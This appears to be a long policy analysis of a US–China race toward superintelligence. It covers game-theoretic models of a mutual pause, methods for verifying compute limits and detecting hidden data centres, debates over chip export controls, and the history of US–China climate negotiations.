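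Good information about the rival can help for most of the race and then do harm at the end. While monitoring shows that the rival is years from success, a state has time to be careful. If it shows that the rival is about to succeed, the state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose. Tan argues for this final sprint but does not derive it from the equations. It does fit the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that well-informed rivals take more risks when the race is close. An agreement would therefore work better if monitoring could show that both sides are complying without revealing exactly how close each is to a breakthrough, though it may not be possible to separate the two completely.

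Sharing the benefits would weaken the reason to race. In the example above, the second-place player would have to receive about 44% of the benefits before both players would wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. A promise that large would be hard to believe, because the winner could break it.

Tan also expects small disasters to do little to slow the race, because they give states more information about the size of the danger but don't change the advantage of being first. In the trust game, by contrast, the same information could make a mutual pause stable. The events of 2026 fit either view. After the July attack on Hugging Face, several company heads asked for slower development, but the US government refused.

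### How realistic are the assumptions?

Neither the United States nor China is a unified actor, as the dispute between Trump and the heads of American AI companies showed. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that treating each state as unified is a limitation. An American president might claim credit for an AI boom within a four-year term and leave the dangers to a successor, so a pause could be in the country's interest but not the president's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that technology companies with privileged information may have exaggerated the Chinese threat, as interest groups did in earlier arms races. If so, Washington could be treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma partly because companies persuaded it to.

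A limit could also fail because a third country catches up. The United States and China are far enough ahead for a two-player model to be reasonable at first, but it becomes less accurate the longer they pause.

Nobody knows how much the first country to build superintelligence would gain. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived, and others who expect countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. Either outcome would reduce the winner's advantage and make a pause easier to accept. But even a false belief that the winner takes everything can sustain a race, because governments act on what they expect.

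A common argument for racing is that a large lead gives the leader time to work on safety. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that leaders take more precautions when their advantage is bigger. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China will not attack before the United States succeeds, and that Washington will use its lead for safety. Most of these models also leave out the chance that the race causes a war. Including it would make racing less attractive for both sides.

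**A shared estimate of the danger.** Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments agree on the shared cost. If Washington put it at 4 in the earlier example and Beijing put it at 2, Beijing would accelerate whatever Washington did, and Washington, expecting this, would accelerate too, so the outcome depends on the less worried side. Each government also has a reason to exaggerate its fears in public, because doing so might persuade the other to stop. Their speeches are therefore weak evidence of what either would accept.

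Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Europe, and Trump has since revoked the order. Two members of the team belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Xi's remark in November 2026 that AI must always remain under human control is some evidence of concern in Beijing. But neither government has said how large a risk of losing control it would accept to win.

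## Could cheating be detected in time?

Verification makes a limit easier to accept only if it exposes cheating while the other side can still respond. Inspectors could already find most large data centres and trace most of the world's AI chips to their owners. They cannot yet reliably check what the chips are computing, and a state that tried hard might hide a site with tens of thousands of them. The time its rival would have to respond is even less certain, because it depends on how quickly a secret programme could catch up.

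### Counting the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' job into three parts: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure nobody uses monitored chips for forbidden work. New chips are the easiest to track because their production depends on a few companies: TSMC, three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry of this kind in 2024. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories to count the chips China makes for itself.

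Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace all but about a million of the rest. China is especially difficult because the low and high estimates of its smuggled chips differ by more than a million H100-equivalents. If China declared its stock on joining an agreement, the United States could not tell from those estimates whether the declaration was a million H100-equivalents short.

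### Finding hidden data centres

The table shows that cooling equipment, which Cottier and Bye used to measure Horinger, is a weaker clue at smaller sites. The last two columns show how long a training run would take at those sites, under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for Horinger.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
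|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 2 days | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 6 months | 48 years |

Satellites work well for finding data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. One program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, satellites are much more useful for enforcing a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP than the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> that Scher and colleagues propose, which a single container of chips could exceed in six months.

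Electricity records have similar limits. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is hard to hide on a public grid. But a state could generate that much power itself, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce a comparable amount. A site using 0.1 megawatts would not stand out among millions of ordinary businesses.

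Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Large secret projects also need many people, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage, partly because governments could start using them with little preparation. The success of these methods would depend on how many people knew about the project and how loyal those people were.

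If inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. A secret site would then be limited to the chips it already had.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The main ones for verification are listed below.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
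|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection, trade data, cloud billing records, rough power monitoring |
| Needs engineering | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Cryptographic locks that several governments must open before a training run |

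Location checks are among the more promising ways to detect cheating. A trusted server sends a coded challenge to a chip and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

To make a training run checkable, the developer would save the model's weights at intervals and record the data used in between. An inspector would later choose a few intervals, repeat the training from the saved weights and check whether the result matched the next saved version. Inspectors would also compare the declared work with the total estimated from the site's power meters. If the chips had done about 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the developer could document only 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the undocumented 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> would be enough for a large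 secret run.

These methods are not ready for use against a government that is trying to cheat. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but that nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate deception. In April 2026 Ansari also found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Researchers are working on these problems. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current that chips draw while running training hidden inside work declared as serving customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture a data centre's network traffic in a form both sides could trust, but so far the device is only a schematic design.

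Counters built into chips could be more precise. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years. If work began now, a treaty could not rely on them until about 2032 at the earliest.

A state would also physically control the chips on its territory. Tampering with thousands of them one at a time is implausible, so Ansari worries more about a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture. Ansari thinks chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

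### What a compute limit misses

If algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 60,000 chips today would need 10,000 next year and fewer than 2,000 the year after to finish in the same time. Within two years, a project that satellites could easily spot would become too small for them to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other kinds of verification do.

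Developers can also spread their work out. A run of 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could in theory look like 58 separate runs of 10<sup>22</sup>, each with a different cloud provider. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers across several continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, and Ansari cites doubts about whether the technique can keep up with the largest runs.

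Some gains in capability don't require forbidden training. A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute when answering, and inspectors who monitored only training would miss this improvement.

### When inspection is itself a threat

Better technology helps only if governments let inspectors use it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state can usually prove it is keeping an agreement by giving its rival enough access, so fear of cheating alone cannot explain why states so seldom limit their weapons. They argue that states avoid such limits because the access would also reveal other secrets that the rival could use in a war or an arms race.

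A deal therefore needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. For example, if deterrence requires a 60% chance of detection, but any monitoring with more than a 40% chance of detecting cheating reveals too much, no agreement is possible. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

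Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

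Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst when forbidden work resembles permitted work and when inspectors would see other secrets at the same site. Both conditions apply to AI data centres. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) lists what an inspector might learn there: how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a laboratory organises its training. A rival could also store the inspection data and learn more from it later with better AI. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the same general point about newer monitoring technologies such as small satellites.

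Daley describes a cycle that can develop when a government fears spying. The government allows less access, which leaves its rival less sure of compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then demand more intrusive inspections, and the fear of spying grows. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. That year's treaty did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Daley recommends designing systems that report compliance and as little else as possible, but says that whether this would work against a hostile state is still conjecture.

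### Would China have to open its models?

Chatham House expects Beijing to refuse outside access to model weights and training, and Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why it might do so even if it intended to comply. Some limits would still be possible, because inspectors can count chips, photograph buildings and read power meters without seeing any weights. Repeating part of a training run requires the weights, but the two governments could do it on computers they controlled jointly. A cap on a model's abilities would be the hardest to reconcile with China's position, because someone would have to test the model itself.

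American companies might have more to lose from sharing weights, since they publish fewer of theirs than Chinese developers do and have more advanced methods to protect.

China's most sensitive secrets may concern hardware. A full chip inventory would show Washington how many smuggled chips China has and how well Huawei's domestic production is going, which American officials could use to tighten export controls. Counting chips reveals less about models than any other form of verification, but Beijing may find it especially hard to accept while those controls remain.

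### How long would the other side have?

Even inspections that both governments accept have to work quickly. If they expose a secret project only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they provide "information, not a warning", as Daley puts it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how much time a government would have. In the main example, one country is six months behind the other when both pause capability research for 36 months. They continue safety research and pay for monitoring, and either could secretly resume development.

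**Catch-up time.** The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning methods that spread from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

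*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research. When *u* is about 4, catching up takes twice as long as the lag.

The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. Its response window is therefore the catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that started cheating in month 24 would have four times the research capacity it had at the start of the pause, and would catch up in 5.74 months. The window therefore shrinks as the pause goes on, even though the gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

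**The cost of deterrence.** Gan uses prisoner's dilemma payoffs: each country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1 point if both race, while one that cheats without a response from its rival gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the race resumes and it gets 1. A chance *p* of being caught is enough to deter cheating when

(1 × *p*) + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *p* must be at least 32%. Inspectors have to achieve this within the response window, so half the time requires twice the monitoring. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 points it gains by pausing instead of racing.

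| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring (points) | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 points when the window shrinks to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. In this example, that happens in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the governments would no longer find deterrence worthwhile.

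### What the dates depend on

The date moves a good deal when Gan changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
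| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous and therefore more valuable to both countries. With cheaper monitoring, the calculation stops at month 31.8 because the pause would then end before a cheating country could catch up.

If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. The American lead in compute thus gives Washington more time to respond to Chinese cheating.

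Most of these inputs are assumptions. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that presents them as judgements, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of AI. Gan also invents the cost of monitoring and assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. China would also need time to respond to American cheating, and Gan fixes that window at 12 months. If it also shrank as compute grew, cooperation could end in month 12.4.

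The assumed danger matters even more. The payoffs are based on a 10% chance of catastrophe if both pause and 40% if both race, but the scenario's own figures are 2.3% and 80%. With the scenario's figures, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. Cooperation would become possible only in month 6.1, once safety research had made a race less deadly, and would end in month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation would end almost immediately.

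In the example, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a serious defeat. But a follower that cheated from the first day would still lose the longer race, because the leader would restart on schedule and reach the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. The response window is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, such as in a military confrontation.

Deterrence may also be too low a standard. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping detection until it was too late. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching it within 12 months would need six times as much monitoring. The burden of that monitoring would be 5.2 points, compared with the 1.5 points the agreement is worth.

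The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than the specific dates. As long as compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret programme can catch up faster, so a treaty that also froze the number of chips would slow or stop the shrinking.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it reveals. Suppose joining the agreement also lost each country half a point of security, whatever happened next. By Gan's formulas, the critical window would lengthen from 6.9 to 10.3 months, and cooperation would end just before month 6 instead of near month 19.

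## Do chip export controls make an agreement more or less likely?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Supporters of these export controls think the controls give China a reason to bargain and give the United States enough of a lead to slow down safely. Opponents think the controls convince Beijing that any American proposal to limit AI is an attempt to hold China back. Washington has never publicly offered to relax the controls in return for a limit on AI, so neither side's main claim has been tested.

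### From the 2022 rules to the H200 licences

The controls grew partly out of concern about AI safety. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo traces them to researchers who argued that governments could control AI development through its hardware. The researchers worried about misuse in general, but by 2022 American policymakers applied the idea mainly to China. That October, the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and again in late 2024. Its last measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips.

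The Trump administration has changed direction several times. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules. In May it said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In July it let H20 sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described this as part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Later that year, after meeting Xi, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications one by one in January 2026, and the government collects a 25% tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States.

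This time Beijing was slower than Washington to allow the sales. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Chinese government was then preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Each approved company could buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

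### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new rule mainly concerns chips outside China, because Chinese companies rent a lot of American computing power in foreign data centres. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use its chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

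Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American government's measure of chip output. A single H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A frontier training run needs far more than that, so the rule should cover almost any large rental by a Chinese developer. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

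The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Lutnick judged that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, which makes it look like a bargaining move, but it also had a domestic cause. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for sending chips to China. According to the official announcement (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the American side in the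 AI talks, so he is well placed to trade the restriction away, but his Chinese counterparts have little reason to treat chips and AI safety as separate subjects.

### What can China buy now?

As of early December 2026, American companies can still apply for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, but Nvidia's newer and more powerful chips remain off limits.

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the previous quarter. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

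Beijing's own restrictions may matter just as much. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would come to only $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of the usual price. But even a much smaller stockpile would mean that China was turning away chips that Washington was willing to let it buy.

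### How controls could help

Amodei is the best-known advocate of strict controls. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that democracies use their lead in AI to isolate their worst adversaries, who would eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". By 2026 he was also arguing that a longer lead would let American companies slow down without being overtaken.

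The recent H200 licences show roughly how much a sale might shorten the American lead. Ten approved companies could each buy 100,000 H200s, for a total of a million chips with about the same raw computing power as H100s. That would raise China's total from about 2.7 million H100-equivalents to 3.7 million and reduce the American advantage from sevenfold to about fivefold. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, China would need 11 months instead of 13 to make up the difference, and repeated sales of this size could end the American lead.

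A lead in compute also gives the United States more time to respond to cheating, as in Gan's model of a pause.

A wider gap, however, makes the follower less willing to pause. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives, for each state, the minimum harm from a catastrophe at which it prefers to pause if the other does, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 0.

| Capability gap | Leader | Follower |
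|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.6 |

At a gap of 0.2, the leader would agree to pause even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing. The follower would have to fear a catastrophe more than twice as much as it would at parity, because a pause would preserve its disadvantage. Controls that widen the gap would therefore make a pause easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing. The United States would have to offer something in return, most obviously access to chips.

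Washington has shown that it will relax chip export controls as part of a bargain. It let H20 sales resume under the deal on magnets, and it allows sales of H200s, which it once considered too dangerous to sell, in return for a 25% tariff. But these bargains brought minerals, revenue and calmer trade relations, and no limit on AI. The leverage argument also conflicts with itself, because every chip the United States sells to obtain an agreement reduces the lead that was supposed to make the agreement safe. The United States would therefore have to value the limit more than the lead it gave up.

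### How controls could get in the way

Triolo argues that the controls have blocked progress towards international rules for AI safety. The rules cannot work worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and he thinks they will not join while the United States is trying to slow them down. He points out that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

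The November rule supports part of this case. According to Johnson, its text says it will make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". That aim covers civilian as well as military AI. If the United States later proposed a cap on training, Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether it was pursuing the same aim by other means. A cap that also bound American companies would ease some of that suspicion, but not all of it if China had far fewer chips to begin with.

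Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, saying the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry said which commitment the rule had broken.

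Even so, the controls have not stopped China from talking about safety. In November 2023 China signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain, two weeks after the United States tightened its chip rules. In 2026 Xi met Trump on the day the new rule took effect. Trump said afterwards that both wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Triolo's claim is more plausible for binding limits, which would require China to restrict its own developers and admit inspectors.

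Nvidia has long argued that controls help its Chinese competitors, and in May 2025 Huang called them "a failure" that had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own products. Nvidia has a financial interest in selling to China, but the trend he described is real. James reports that domestic chips had already taken over much of the Chinese market by the time the first H200s arrived.

The policy behind that trend predates the controls, since self-sufficiency in chips was already a goal of China's 2015 industrial plan, but the controls probably made it more urgent. Relaxing them now might not reverse it, because Beijing has limited imports even of chips that its companies want. China still depends on foreign technology, though, because Huawei produces much less computing power than Nvidia.

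The longer export controls push China to make its own chips, the more of its compute will come from Chinese factories rather than from the few foreign companies whose output inspectors could count most easily.

The controls have also made Beijing more suspicious of monitoring technology. In July 2025, after members of Congress proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Location checks could also help verify an agreement, but Beijing first encountered them as a way to enforce US export controls.

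Triolo also worries about Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI and relied on Taiwanese chips that China could not buy, they might attack or blockade the island when they otherwise would not. Nobody can estimate how likely this is, but China would have less reason to do it if it could buy the same chips.

### Smuggling and Huang's testimony

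On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he and Nvidia had long denied this. Huang said the company obeys export rules but cannot control its chips once they move through the supply chain. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

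A chipmaker may know little about what happens to its chips after it sells them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a customer, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

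When a senator asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, Huang replied that the people using the chips were "not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said Nvidia had developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help verify where its chips are, but that some customers and countries might not accept it.

Smuggling is evidence for both views of the controls. Buyers would not pay smugglers and risk American sanctions if Chinese chips worked as well for them, so access to legal chips must be worth something to Chinese companies. But the black market also reduces what China needs from Washington. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China through 2025 amount to about two thirds of what the ten licensed companies could buy. The Chinese government, which would be the one signing an agreement, has also been more willing than those companies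 to do without American chips.

Smuggled chips would also complicate any agreement that relied on counting compute. To report its total honestly, China would have to declare chips that reached it in violation of American law, and American prosecutors could use that declaration to identify the smugglers.

The hearing showed how hard it would be for a president to offer China chips in a deal. Huang argued that American companies should be able to sell older chips abroad if the government permits it. Republican senator Katie Britt called his position "totally unacceptable", and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to China "slammed shut". The White House said that America's most advanced chips must go to American developers, "not Chinese shell companies". Chinese negotiators who followed the hearing would have reason to doubt that Congress would let a president keep a promise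 of chips.

### Why the September talks left chips out

In September 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks on an AI incident channel excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc describes these controls as the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

Leaving export controls out made a quick agreement possible. The two governments could promise to warn each other about accidents without settling who may own how much compute. Bessent did not have to defend a chip concession in Congress, and He Lifeng did not have to accept the controls as legitimate to discuss safety. The omission also let Washington issue the November rule without clearly breaking its word.

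It also ruled out the most obvious trade, in which China would accept a limit on frontier models and the United States would relax some controls. Even a modest cap on compute would be difficult to negotiate on these terms, because the two governments would have to discuss how many chips each country has, where they are and how many more it may acquire. Export controls affect all three for China. Talks that exclude chips can produce warnings, shared testing methods and bans on particular uses, but probably not a limit on development.

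### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The leverage and grievance views predict different Chinese behaviour.

| American action | If controls are leverage | If controls are mainly a grievance |
|---|---|---|
| Tightens controls | China offers more on AI to get relief | China hardens its position or leaves the AI talks |
| Relaxes controls without conditions | China takes the chips and loses interest in limits | China becomes more willing to discuss limits |
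| Offers chips for a verified limit | China bargains over the price | China refuses, or demands an end to all controls first |

The record is too short to decide between these views. Washington relaxed its rules in January 2026, and the two presidents agreed on new AI talks in May. This fits the grievance view, but the trade truce of late 2025 could explain both events. After Washington tightened the rules in November, China threatened countermeasures but announced neither a concession on AI nor a withdrawal from the dialogue. The session planned for that month does not seem to have taken place, but Bessent had already described the dialogue as unfinished before the new rule appeared.

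China's choice of countermeasures would help show how it views the controls. In October 2025 it responded to American restrictions by imposing controls on rare earths, then suspended them under the truce. If it responds to the November rule in the same way, it is probably treating chips as a trade dispute that can coexist with work on safety. If it instead cancels the AI dialogue, much as it suspended the nuclear talks in 2024, that would be much stronger evidence for the grievance view.

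Beijing's import policy is another test of how much bargaining power American chips give Washington. If Beijing admits the H200s waiting in Hong Kong when Chinese developers run short, then access to American chips still has bargaining value. If it keeps them out during a serious shortage, Washington has less to offer than Amodei's argument requires, and relaxing the controls would also do less to win China's cooperation than Triolo hopes.

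The United States could test whether chips can help secure a limit by offering to license a fixed number of them in return for a specific Chinese commitment that it could check, and by accepting a matching commitment itself. A Chinese counteroffer would show that chips can help. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because Beijing might object to the limit, the inspections or the idea of trading safety promises for chips, and only the details of its reply could show which.

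## How did the two countries dispute responsibility for emissions?

The United States and China have argued for more than 30 years about limits on greenhouse gases. The most important, carbon dioxide, comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas. Much of it stays in the air for centuries, so a country's past emissions still warm the planet. The United States has emitted more over time than any other country, while China has accounted for much of the growth in global emissions since 2000. Each has used the other's record to argue that the other should do more.

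### The bargain of 1992

In May 1992 governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. The US Senate consented to it that October, and China ratified it the following January. Article 3 bases climate action on countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which means that all states must act but richer and earlier emitters must do more.

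The convention put the principle into practice with two lists. Annex I named the industrialised countries, including Russia and other former communist states, and gave them a non-binding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Annex II named only the wealthier members of that group, which also had to help pay for action in poorer countries. China was on neither list. It had to report its emissions and run a climate programme, but the convention said that how much developing countries did would depend on the money and technology they received.

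The division matched the two countries' emissions and incomes at the time. In 1990 the average American emitted about nine times as much carbon dioxide as the average Chinese person, and most people in China were poor. The year before the convention, China hosted ministers from 41 developing countries, who declared that the developed world was mainly responsible for the problem and should act first.

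The United States never accepted that reasoning in full. "Responsibilities" can imply blame for past harm, while "capabilities" refers only to the ability to act. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted a month after the convention, came closer to assigning blame because it referred to countries' different contributions to environmental damage. The United States therefore stated for the record that it accepted no new obligations or liabilities under that principle, and no reduction in the responsibilities of developing countries. It was willing to lead because it had the wealth and technology to do so, but it would not accept a duty to make up for past harm.

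### Kyoto

By 1995 it was clear that many rich countries would miss the voluntary aim for 2000. At a conference in Berlin, the convention's members agreed to negotiate numerical targets for Annex I countries. In the same decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, they promised that these talks would "not introduce any new commitments for Parties not included in Annex I". The Clinton administration accepted that condition, which protected China from any target in the next treaty.

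In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that required Annex I countries to limit their emissions without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. The senators named China among the countries that the planned treaty would exempt, and warned that developing countries' emissions could pass those of rich countries as early as 2015.

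The Byrd–Hagel resolution did not require China to make the same cuts as the United States. A Chinese promise to slow the growth of its emissions might have met the resolution's first condition, but the Berlin Mandate ruled out even that. The resolution had no legal force, but no senator had voted against it, and a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate.

Negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol that December. It required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels over 2008–2012. The American target was 7%. Because US emissions were rising, meeting it would have meant emitting about 30% less in 2010 than government forecasters then expected. China had no target. At Kyoto, China and other large developing countries blocked an article that would have let developing countries volunteer for one, because they feared that rich countries would pressure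 them to do so.

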